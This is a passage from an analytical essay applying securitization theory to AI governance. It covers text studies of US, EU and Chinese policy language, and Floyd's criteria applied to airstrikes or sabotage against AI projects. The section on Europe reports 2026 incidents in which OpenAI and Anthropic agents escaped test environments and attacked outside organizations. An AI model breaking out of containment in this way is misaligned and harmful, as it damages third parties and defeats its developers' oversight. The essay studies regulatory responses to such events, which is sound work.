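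Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which policies will fail. She takes the Baruch Plan as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. The Soviet Union saw that plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China could easily see an American-led ban on AI the same way.

### A rule that binds only the weak

If nuclear weapons protect a data center, a ban enforced by strikes will in practice bind only countries without such weapons. Critics call the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair for a similar reason, and Hatz notes that AI proposals built around a club of advanced states invite the same complaint. Governments that expect to be the only targets also have little reason to report suspicious projects or let in inspectors.

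The reply is that a rule can reduce danger even if it can't be enforced against everyone. Police who cannot arrest the head of a crime syndicate still make a city safer by arresting other murderers. Similarly, fewer AI projects would mean fewer chances of disaster, provided the projects fail independently.

How much safer the world becomes when some projects are closed depends on how much of the risk came from them. Suppose the two leading countries each run a project with an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and eight smaller countries each run one with a 0.5 percent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 19 percent. Closing all eight small projects lowers it to about 15 percent, while closing just one of the large ones lowers it to about 12 percent. Yudkowsky would expect even less from partial enforcement, since he thinks the remaining projects would reach the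 same result a little later.

If the United States and China have already stopped, then by the same figures the eight small projects carry all of the remaining danger, about 4 percent, and that share will grow as better algorithms let smaller clusters do more. Enforcement against weaker states is therefore worth much more, and less unfair, after strong states have bound themselves. The nuclear precedent suggests the same order. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of the bomb.

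Weaker states would also want something in return. The treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear power. Hatz describes a 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", whose members would likewise share the benefits of AI widely, while regulating their own most advanced AI and restricting supplies to countries that stay out. A mid-sized government might accept that bargain if it got useful AI without building a dangerous cluster. It would have much less reason to accept if the countries offering the bargain were still racing each other.

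## Emergency threat or manageable risk

Under a bargain such as "Chips for Peace", governments would regulate dangerous AI for decades, much as they regulate nuclear power. They would treat it as a hazard to manage indefinitely rather than an enemy to defeat. A speaker who describes AI this way may be as worried as someone who wants an airstrike, but asks the audience to support long-term regulation instead of military force.

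### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, an article on climate change, Olaf Corry (2012) proposed the term "riskification" for this approach. He distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. An arsonist is a threat to a town, and its tightly packed wooden houses are a risk. The threat ends when the police catch the arsonist, but the town needs building codes, fire breaks and a fire brigade for as long as people live in the houses. Corry calls managing such conditions "second-order" security and associates it with long-term precaution.

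Corry was answering scholars who thought that risk had become the new form of security and that exceptional measures were becoming permanent. He held that the politics of risk is separate from securitization and has its own advantages and dangers. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023), a study of Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, instead treats threat and risk as two types of securitization. The term "risk-based securitization" follows that usage. Corry would presumably object to the term, because if securitization covers building codes, calling an issue "securitized" no longer implies that anyone has broken the normal rules.

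In ordinary politics, by contrast, people weigh a problem against other things they want. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) give education policy as an example. They place the three approaches on a scale from ordinary policymaking, through degrees of riskification, to emergency treatment.

The table applies the scheme to one danger, that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) could break out of a company's test environment and attack other people's computers.

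| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a minister says | Escaped agents will cripple our hospitals unless we stop them now | Companies test powerful agents behind weak barriers, so break-ins will keep happening | A company whose agents damage someone's computers should pay for it |
| What she asks for | Power to seize the company's servers without a court order | Inspections, incident reports and wide safety margins | A liability law that doesn't cost software firms too much |
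| When the work ends | When the agents are gone | Never | When parliament has voted, until somebody reopens the question |

A minister could judge the next break-in equally likely whether they treat it as a matter for the security services, a regulator or the courts. The word "risk" does not show which approach a speaker has in mind, since someone who warns of a "risk of extinction" may want emergency powers immediately.

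Managing a danger as a risk has drawbacks. Barquet and colleagues warn that experts usually manage risks out of public view, and that portraying danger as being everywhere can justify controls over a whole population. In the four Dutch, Swedish and Norwegian cities they studied, risk management turned climate change into a technical matter with little urgency. Rhinard and colleagues found that officials presented risk management as "business as usual", which makes it hard for voters to notice something they might want to object to.

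### Twenty-five American texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) used this scheme to sort what influential Americans were saying about AI. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). Each text had to come through an established channel, from someone with the power or expertise to shape debate. They found the government texts by searching official websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and they included some that took a contrary view.

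They then labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation". They drew the first codes from securitization theory, added more after a round of reading, and counted how often each code occurred and which ones occurred together.

Their clearest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

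| Share of all codings in the document | Commission report | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report mentions China 696 times. In the executive order, "risk" alone accounts for 42 percent of the codings. (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list the commission's 2019 interim report as their source, but that many mentions of China would fit its final report of 2021, which ran to more than 700 pages, rather better.)

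Their main explanation is that the two bodies had different jobs. Congress created the commission to think about national security, while the White House was telling government departments how to manage a technology. They also considered whether the party in power made the difference, since most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They had too few texts to tell, and one of Trump's orders, from December 2020, leans toward risk. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, treated AI as an ordinary political matter.

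Across all the texts, "regulation" occurs with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" seven times. "Risk" is about three times as common as "threat" overall, which explains some of the gap, but a ratio of more than nine to one suggests that people who wrote about regulation favored the language of risk. "Militarization" occurs with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, which is close to the overall ratio of the two words.

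It is less clear that the codes can separate documents that securitize AI from documents that merely discuss armies. The highest "militarization" figure that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report, 43.7 percent, belongs to a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan background. Because the briefing was about military uses of AI, a high score was almost inevitable and does not by itself show that the briefing presented AI as an emergency. The study also cannot show how common talk of AI as a security issue or danger was in Washington generally, because the search targeted government documents that made those connections.

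Governments can also use unusual powers while describing AI risks calmly. Biden's order required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such reporting is standard practice for drugs and aircraft and needs no securitization, whereas government registration and control of every AI model above a certain ability probably would need it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

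### Scientists' warnings and national measures

The scientists in the sample mostly described a danger to humanity as a whole. Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. They warned of catastrophic or even existential risks, but asked for technical research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this a risk-based form of macrosecuritization. Aschenbrenner's essay was an exception because he appealed to the free world against China.

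The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 has been classified as threat-based because it ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That classification is debatable, since the statement says reducing the risk should be "a global priority" but names no enemy and proposes no specific measure. Governments call many issues priorities while leaving them to ordinary ministries.

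Sears expected national securitization to crowd out the protection of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the referent object matters less than how people describe the threat and what they do about it. If a government fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, it may require AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology and DNA suppliers to screen orders. It would be acting to protect its own citizens, but foreigners would be safer too. A government that makes companies guard their models' weights against Chinese spies also keeps those weights from criminals. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and its decision left fewer of them in the world.

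They accept that national securitization can also do harm. A government may build AI weapons, spend heavily to overtake a rival or, at the extreme, bomb the rival's data centers. In their examples, the measures that protect everyone mostly restrict a country's own companies, while the harmful ones aim to get ahead of another country. Some measures can both protect and harm. Better security for model weights keeps them from terrorists, but it also protects a country's lead and so makes racing more attractive.

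### One vocabulary in three capitals

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* examined US, EU and Chinese official texts from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's executive order on AI, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A computer program moved a 15-word window through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. The resulting network for each government links terms that often appeared together.

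The study measures how strongly two terms are associated by comparing how often they appear in the same window with how often they would by chance. If P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and P(x,y) is the share that contains both, the score is log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] divided by −log₂ P(x,y). It is 0 when the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always appear together. For example, two terms that each occur in 10 percent of windows would appear together in 1 percent by chance. If they appear together in 5 percent, the score is about 0.54.

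| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected term | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Most influential terms | Conformity assessment, certification bodies, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labeling |
| Term closest to "safety" | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |

According to the study, the EU treats AI as a product to certify before sale, the United States treats it as an engineering system whose harms each sector manages for itself, and China treats it as social infrastructure whose output the state must keep stable. Officials who all endorse "AI safety" may therefore mean different things by it. The study calls this "structural incommensurability" and argues that it explains coordination failures better than rivalry does.

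The evidence is much stronger for Europe than for the United States. In the European texts, "health" and "safety" appear together in 715 overlapping 15-word windows. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability", the two terms most closely tied to "safety", appear in only 15 windows each. A single use of a word can fall within up to 15 windows, so each term probably occurs just once. "Finance", one of the most influential American terms, occurs six times. The type of document may also explain some of the contrast, since a law as long as the AI Act has to specify procedures that an executive order can leave to others.

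Even if the three governments mean different things by safety, they could still coordinate. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas of security but agreed on how to count missile launchers. A treaty limiting chips would need a shared definition of a chip. The study's warning applies better to loose arrangements, such as the dialogue on "super intelligence" that Trump and Xi set up in September 2026.

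Part of the finding for China comes from the language. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a word count will group technical safety with national security, whichever the writer meant. The terms around it are more informative. They include "stability" and "society", but also "testing", "grading" and "filing", which are tools officials use when they expect to manage a problem for years.

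Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, and that old anxieties about technological backwardness helped it do so. Here the threat is falling behind, and the remedy is to build more AI. Beijing can make this argument to investors and provincial officials while its regulators treat chatbots as a risk to social order.

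### What a count cannot find

Both text studies find securitizing moves, or language that could support them, but neither can show that an audience accepted them, which the 1998 book requires for securitization. The 696 mentions of China show what the commission wanted Congress to worry about. To learn whether Congress agreed, a researcher would have to look at votes, budgets and committee minutes.

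How often officials use a word is also a poor measure of its effect. A president who says "existential threat" once, on the night of an attack, may change more than a commission that repeats a word across 700 pages. Nobody can count the words officials speak in private, as they reportedly did when the NSA asked AI companies to stop their encryption research.

The American texts are also old for this subject. The newest in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's sample date from 2024, and the network study stops in 2025. Neither covers the resignations, encryption discoveries or escaped agents of 2026, any of which could have changed how officials in Washington talk about AI.

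### Europe and the escaped agents

Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped in the summer of 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as a victim of OpenAI's agents. It reports that Anthropic's Claude also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

A European politician who wanted to declare an emergency could point to incidents that had real victims and for which foreign companies were responsible. Alarming language was also already in the press. An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called the questions raised by AI's acceleration "potentially existential". The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reported that a co-founder of Google DeepMind had described the incidents as "early warning shots".

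Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, came close to the language of threat. She warned in July, in her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that software flaws found with AI could endanger infrastructure and society. In August she told a Finnish broadcaster that the EU considered losing control of AI one of the most serious security risks. But she added, "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it", according to The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). She said companies must assess and monitor their models continuously, which is almost exactly what Corry means by riskification.

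The law she relied on already covered the danger, at least on paper. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address. On August 2, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties.

The European Commission then followed ordinary regulatory procedure. On October 9 it held a special meeting of its scientific panel about loss-of-control incidents, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, including on whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In early December,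 Stanciuc writes, Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January, while the Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3 percent of yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company that sells $50 billion a year.

This does not look like failed securitization, because the Commission never asked for extraordinary measures. Virkkunen said in Dublin that it was ready to take "all necessary steps". The fuller quotation in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) shows that she meant steps to make companies obey the AI Act, although the phrase alone sounds like the start of an emergency. By Sears's stricter test, the case might still be a failure if the fines did not remove a danger to everyone.

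There is good evidence that Europe's approach was deliberate. Legislators had adopted the AI Act in 2024, before the incidents, and the Commission had recruited 60 independent experts to help enforce it. On October 9, Virkkunen said Europe was "well equipped" and that the law covered "the whole life cycle" of advanced models, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

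The Commission also had few other options. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Commission has no army or intelligence service. Officials with only regulatory tools tend to describe problems as regulatory, much as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that a body's mandate shaped its language in Washington. Most likely, European legislators chose this approach in advance and the Commission had no other ready to use by 2026.

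This response may be too weak even for the incidents that prompted it. The AI Act exempts research, and both escapes happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the law covers models that get out of a test environment. Bloomberg's sources thought the companies could still be liable for assessing risks badly during internal research, but some lawyers doubt it. If the lawyers are right, the law has a gap in the period before a model is sold, when an uncontrolled model is most likely to appear. The Commission would then have to ask for an amendment, which could take years.

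The AI Office is also small. In June, it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The public cannot see much of its work, as Barquet and colleagues would expect. The scientific panel's members have signed confidentiality declarations, and news of the planned investigations came from unnamed sources.

Ordinary regulation can still be drastic. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model or order it off the European market. A company might lose far more from either step than from a fine, but neither would be an extraordinary measure, because the Commission would be applying an existing rule.

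The method depends on learning from failures. For example, after an agent breaks into a website, the regulator asks how it happened and the company builds a better barrier. This suits break-ins like those of 2026, but it helps with the fatal first failure that Yudkowsky expects only to the extent that stricter testing makes that failure less likely.

Whether an AI incident is treated as an emergency or a manageable risk also depends on who owns the system. OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep their European customers, so they answer the European Commission's letters. A foreign laboratory that sells nothing in Europe could ignore a fine, and the AI Act does not apply to systems built only for military use. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese or American military project and broke into European hospitals' computer systems, the Commission could not manage the problem by sending its standard questions.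 National governments would have to take over, and their leaders might well describe the same kind of break-in as an attack.

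## Could treating an AI project as an existential threat be justified?

Leaders who called such a break-in an attack might be right. Securitization theory helps predict whether anyone would believe them, but a reader who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may find that a strange thing to study. When someone shouts "fire" in a building, the people inside need to know whether there is a fire, not what authority he had or which of them counted as his audience.

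### If the danger is real

The Copenhagen School replies that its theory is meant to explain what calling something a security issue does. Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, argued that scholars' own approval or disapproval does not affect the answer. The theory therefore implies nothing about whether AI is dangerous. It can help explain why a true warning fails, since people have to believe a warning before they act on it, and why a false one succeeds, as the warning about Iraq's weapons did in 2003.

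This reply protects the theory but doesn't help a president decide whether to bomb a data center. Taureck accepted that limit and pointed to a wider field that Wæver had proposed, "securitization studies", in which analysts can argue for or against particular emergency measures. Analysts can't stay entirely out of politics anyway, because, as the security scholar Jef Huysmans observed, anyone who writes about a problem as a security issue may help to make it one. A careful article on when governments may bomb data centers makes the idea a little more familiar, even if it concludes that they never should.

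Knudsen (2001), in *Post-Copenhagen Security Studies*, wanted scholars to keep studying real dangers. He found the concept of securitization useful for studying how governments make policy, but objected that it reduced threats to a matter of domestic politics. He conceded that politicians do imagine threats, but argued that large numbers of them rarely imagine the same one at the same time. Two years later, 412 British MPs voted for a war over weapons that did not exist, which weakens that argument. His point about urgency is stronger. Some situations do require fast action, and scholars who treat urgency only as a means of persuasion will not work out how a democracy should handle them.

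These views are easier to combine than the dispute suggests, because a danger can exist whatever anyone says about it and somebody must still decide that it justifies breaking the rules. In 1666 nobody in London doubted that the city was burning, but the lord mayor hesitated to pull down houses in the fire's path without their owners' consent.

### Floyd's criteria

Taureck later published under the name Rita Floyd, and in *The Morality of Security* (2019) she took up the moral question she had once placed outside the theory. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, summarizes her answer, which she modeled on the just war tradition, a centuries-old body of thought about when and how states may fight. Five conditions must hold before anyone resorts to emergency measures:

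1. Just reason: there is an objective existential threat, meaning a sufficiently high probability that something will destroy the referent object or its essential character.
2. Just referent: the thing under threat deserves protection. People always do. A state does only if it meets a minimum of its people's basic needs and respects the needs of outsiders.
3. Right intention: the securitizing actor sincerely aims to protect the referent object it named.
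4. Proportionality: the expected good exceeds the expected harm, and the only good that counts is protection from the threat.
5. Chance of success: emergency measures are more likely to remove the threat than less harmful alternatives are.

Three more conditions apply to the measures themselves. They must address only the threat that prompted them, they must be effective while risking as little harm as possible, and the people who carry them out must respect certain human rights.

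In a later chapter, *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd explains that a threat is "objective" if the available evidence gives people decisive reason to believe in it, since they could know all the facts only in hindsight. She also includes unintended harm that people cause through obliviousness or neglect, which would cover an AI company that only wants to sell software. But she does not say how probable the harm must be, and the dispute over whether AI is an existential threat is mostly about probability.

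Floyd defines securitization by its use of harmful measures, such as detention or violence, that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable. Paul Roe objects that a legislature can approve such measures after a long, normal debate, so harm does not separate emergencies from ordinary politics. But Floyd's definition has an advantage for AI. In the Copenhagen School's terms, a strike on a country that had ratified MIRI's draft treaty might count as ordinary law enforcement, but Floyd's criteria would still apply because the strike could kill people.

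She leaves out two conditions from the just war tradition, legitimate authority and last resort. Without the first, private groups may securitize when states fail to protect people from a real existential threat, using means that include civil disobedience and sabotage. This is awkward because people convinced that AI companies are about to kill everyone could claim the same permission. But attacking a company would fail the test of success because, as Yudkowsky argued, other companies would carry on. Since the attack would not remove the danger, it would also do no good to outweigh its harm.

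Floyd applies the last-resort condition only when deciding whether someone has a duty to act. A government may take emergency measures once the evidence suggests that nothing milder would work as well, but it has a duty to take them only after ordinary measures have failed, or when it is plainly too late to try any, as when missiles are already in the air. Even then, the duty can lapse if acting would require a very great sacrifice from the government. On this view, the United States could not have a duty to start a nuclear war over a Chinese data center, even if it had very good reason to fear what was inside.

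### Three ways to stop a project

The table applies Floyd's criteria to three hypothetical cases. In the first, a coalition enforcing a treaty bombs a data center in a country that never joined. In the second, a state secretly corrupts a rival's training run. In the third, a government uses powers it does not normally have to order a domestic company to suspend a training run.

| Criterion | Airstrike under a treaty | Covert sabotage by a rival | Emergency halt at home |
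|---|---|---|---|
| Just reason | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed, but officials can inspect the model |
| Just referent | Met, if it is humanity | Met for people, open to argument for governments | Met, if it is the public or humanity |
| Right intention | Plausible if members have stopped too | Doubtful while the saboteur keeps racing | Plausible, unless officials have a grudge |
| Proportionality | Depends on the risk of war | Depends on how the rival responds | Probably met if the threat is real |
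| Chance of success | Good against the building, unclear against the danger | Perhaps only a delay | Good against one project, poor if others continue |
| Conduct | Hard to spare staff and shared computers | Effects may spread or backfire | Courts can review it |

The coalition would need evidence about the particular data center. MIRI's draft treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits is aiming at superintelligence, but that presumption is not a reason to believe that the model is dangerous. Violating the treaty would therefore not meet the first criterion by itself.

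Whether the target had signed the treaty matters less to Floyd than it would to a lawyer, because her theory doesn't test whether an actor has the authority to act. The treaty helps its members justify an attack in other ways. Those that have closed their own large data centers can show that they are not just protecting a lead, and their inspectors may have learned what a dangerous project looks like. Members would still have to show that bombing was more likely to work than denying the country chips, which is hard when the training run has just started and easier when it is nearly finished.

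The referent object depends on what the saboteur fears. If it fears that nobody can control the AI, the referent object is humanity. If it fears domination, the referent object is the state or its political order. Floyd counts the loss of a state's essential character as existential, but the state must also qualify for protection. Floyd treats autonomy as a basic human need, so critics of one-party rule would say that China's government does not qualify. Chinese officials could reply by asking how well the United States respected the needs of Iraqis. The people of both countries qualify whether or not their governments do.

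Floyd also rules out lethal responses to nonlethal threats. A government that feared only the loss of its independence could perhaps justify hacking a rival's laboratory, but not assassinating the researchers, which Delaney lists as an option. Intention is a bigger problem, because a state that wrecks its rival's training run and continues its own gains an advantage that Floyd does not allow it to count as a good. MAIM would produce many cases like this. Because the sabotage is secret, outsiders would also have trouble judging whether the saboteur was sincere.

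The domestic halt is the easiest of the three to justify. Officials can examine the model, question the engineers and reverse the order within a day if they were wrong, and the harm is mostly lost money and delayed products. They can still abuse the power, as a judge found in one of Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon. The main weakness of a domestic halt is that it may protect nobody if projects abroad continue. A set of testing rules that other countries copied might achieve more.

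In the symposium on Floyd's book, the criminologist Ian Loader doubted that officials would stop to weigh criteria like these in an emergency, when their whole argument is that there is no time. Floyd answered that in Britain two weeks passed between the first request that people with coronavirus symptoms stay at home and the legal start of the lockdown. A large training run takes weeks or months, so officials who learned of one early would have at least as long. But Loader also quotes Floyd's admission that there may never have been a securitization that met all her criteria, and a strike on an AI project is unlikely to be the first.

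### How the odds decide

Nobody knows the probabilities on which proportionality depends, but invented ones can show how the argument works. Let *p* be the chance that a project causes human extinction if nobody interferes, and *q* the chance that a strike would prevent this. Let *r* be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and *k* the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. (The earlier calculation for rogue data centers used *p* and *q* differently.) A strike lowers the expected loss only if

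*p* × *q* > *r* × *k*

Two imaginary planners both put the chance of war at 5 percent and expect that it would kill half of humanity, so *k* is 0.5 if only people now alive count. They disagree about the AI project and about what a strike would achieve.

| | Alarmed planner | Doubtful planner |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance the project causes extinction | 20% | 2% |
| *q*, chance the strike prevents it | 50% | 20% |
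| *p* × *q* | 10% | 0.4% |
| *r* × *k* | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Effect of a strike on expected loss | Lowers it | Raises it |

Although both planners reason correctly, in a world of eight billion people the alarmed planner expects a strike to save about 600 million lives on balance, while the doubtful planner expects a net loss of about 170 million.

Believing that AI is very dangerous is not enough to justify the strike. If the alarmed planner thought the strike had only a 10 percent chance of preventing extinction, *p* × *q* would be 2 percent, which is too low to justify bombing the data center. And *q* can be low even if every bomb hits its target, because the developer may have copied the weights or another project may reach the same result a year later. Yudkowsky's premise that one project anywhere is enough to kill everyone therefore weakens the case for any single strike, unless a ban is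 working everywhere else.

The value of *k* is partly a moral judgment. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a war that humanity survives, because it also prevents all future generations from existing, might set *k* at 0.01. Then *r* × *k* falls to 0.05 percent, and even the doubtful planner should strike. It is uncomfortable that the decision to strike now could depend on a philosophical view about people who do not yet exist.

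The formula also compares a strike only with doing nothing. Suppose the alarmed planner could instead organize a chip embargo with a 45 percent chance of preventing extinction and a 1 percent chance of causing the same war. The embargo would lower the expected loss by 8.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the strike. Floyd's test of success does not reflect the embargo's advantage, because it compares only the chances of removing the threat, and the strike's chance is slightly higher. Her rule that a measure should risk as little harm as possible does favor the embargo.

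The formula also leaves out the people who would die in the strike itself, wars that stay below the nuclear level, and any good the AI might have done. It doesn't account for the projects that other countries would hide or fortify after seeing the attack, or for the next government that would cite the attack as a precedent. It also treats lives as interchangeable, but the night staff of a data center might reasonably object to being killed on the basis of someone else's estimate of *p*, which would usually come from the government that wants to attack.

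### Wæver's doubts and the problem of speed

Doubts about who makes the estimates resemble Wæver's reasons for preferring desecuritization. He sees a risk that rulers will exploit securitization, and in a passage Floyd quotes, he says it always has some bad effects: leaders start to argue from necessity, the options narrow, and a smaller group makes the decisions. Hansen (2011) adds in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that securitization can let officials keep information from the public, so people who would want the emergency to end may never learn enough to demand it.

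According to Hansen, Wæver's preference grew out of the Cold War. In the 1980s he wanted Eastern European dissidents to be able to change their societies without alarming their rulers into a crackdown. He thought détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs, made this possible because communist leaders who felt secure were less likely to call every demand a threat. Similarly, if Washington declares a Chinese AI project a mortal danger, it will become harder for people in China to argue for inspections and easier to argue for moving the project underground.

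Wæver allows that some prospects are so worrying that a responsible person would securitize "in order to block the worst". Few if any outcomes fit that description better than human extinction. But he gives no general test for such cases, because he thinks every political situation is unique and whoever makes the choice has to answer for it. Floyd disagrees. She thinks general criteria would let the public hold leaders to account, much as the laws of war do, even though governments often break those laws.

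Hobson and Corry are more worried about claims made in humanity's name. They fear that a global security elite, working within the existing hierarchy of states, would decide who speaks for humanity and what it needs. Talk of a single humanity also hides that some people create much more of the danger than others, and that some are much more exposed to it. They note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on dangerous technologies has already followed this reasoning as far as worldwide surveillance and preventive policing. Emergency powers could also last forever if they are directed at a risk rather than a particular enemy.

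One worry about treating an AI project as an existential threat is that it leaves a few powerful people in charge. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States or China could probably block action against itself, while a small country outside the treaty could face an airstrike. This is a good reason to give weaker states a vote and to put expiry dates on the powers of the treaty's council. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because inaction also leaves power with a few people, the executives who decide what their companies build.

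Supporters of emergency measures have a strong reply to Wæver, which is that ordinary politics may be too slow. Floyd suggests trying ordinary politics long enough to see whether it fails. She thinks officials could tell within days or weeks for an outbreak of dengue fever, but might need 18 months or more for climate policy. A self-improving AI system could move faster than a legislature can respond in less time than that. If the first clear sign of failure would be human extinction, officials would have to agree in advance on earlier signs, such as agents that repeatedly escape or a developer that turns inspectors away.

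Emergency politics can be fast. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras, another contributor to the symposium, notes that the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 only 17 days after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The resolution obliged every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism, and nearly all of them reported on their progress within months. No climate treaty has moved nearly that fast. But the committees, databases and laws that followed remain in place, and de Londras doubts that anyone can now dismantle them.

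Legislators can avoid part of this dilemma by creating powers to act quickly before they need them. The European Commission can already order a model off the market under the AI Act. A parliament could similarly let a regulator suspend a training run for 30 days if it states its evidence, with a judge reviewing the order in the first week. The regulator could then act quickly without extraordinary measures. This would not help against a foreign project, where the argument about speed still largely holds.

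### Taking a project out of emergency treatment

To desecuritize an AI project, people have to start dealing with it as something other than a threat. Announcing the change isn't enough because, as Hansen explains, an official who declares that something is no longer a threat is still talking about threats.

Floyd has three rules for ending an emergency. It must end once the threat is gone, or immediately if it was never justified. Ideally, officials announce the end publicly and drop both the alarming language and the special measures. They then try to repair the damage so that the conflict doesn't start again.

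After a domestic halt, for example, independent testers would examine the model and publish what they could. If they found it safe, the government would lift the order, return any seized equipment and compensate the company. If they found it dangerous, the regulator could refuse a license under ordinary law. The emergency would end in either case, even if the project was still dangerous. Ending it is easier if the original order named one project. An emergency over "advanced AI" in general would have no obvious end, since somebody will always be training a more capable model.

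Hansen distinguishes four forms of desecuritization. In one, rival governments resolve the grievance behind the alarm. China and the United States might do this by letting inspectors confirm that neither is training a system above an agreed limit, and by sharing enough of the benefits that falling behind no longer seems disastrous. They would also have to take each other's data centers off their target lists and rely on inspectors rather than saboteurs to monitor them. This would be the most thorough remedy, but no one has yet built the inspection system it requires.

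Officials can also replace one threat with another. The US government might stop worrying about a Chinese laboratory because it now worried about terrorists with downloaded models. The laboratory would be safer, but the habit of treating AI as an emergency would continue. Or officials can stop discussing the matter and leave it to specialists. That may ease tensions, but people still in danger, such as those in countries with no AI industry, would find it harder to be heard.

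In the remaining form, which Wæver had in mind during the Cold War, rivals accept each other's existence, keep the conflict in the background and slowly make it less dangerous. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is a small step of this kind. Each government can use it without trusting the other, and neither has promised to leave the other's data centers alone.
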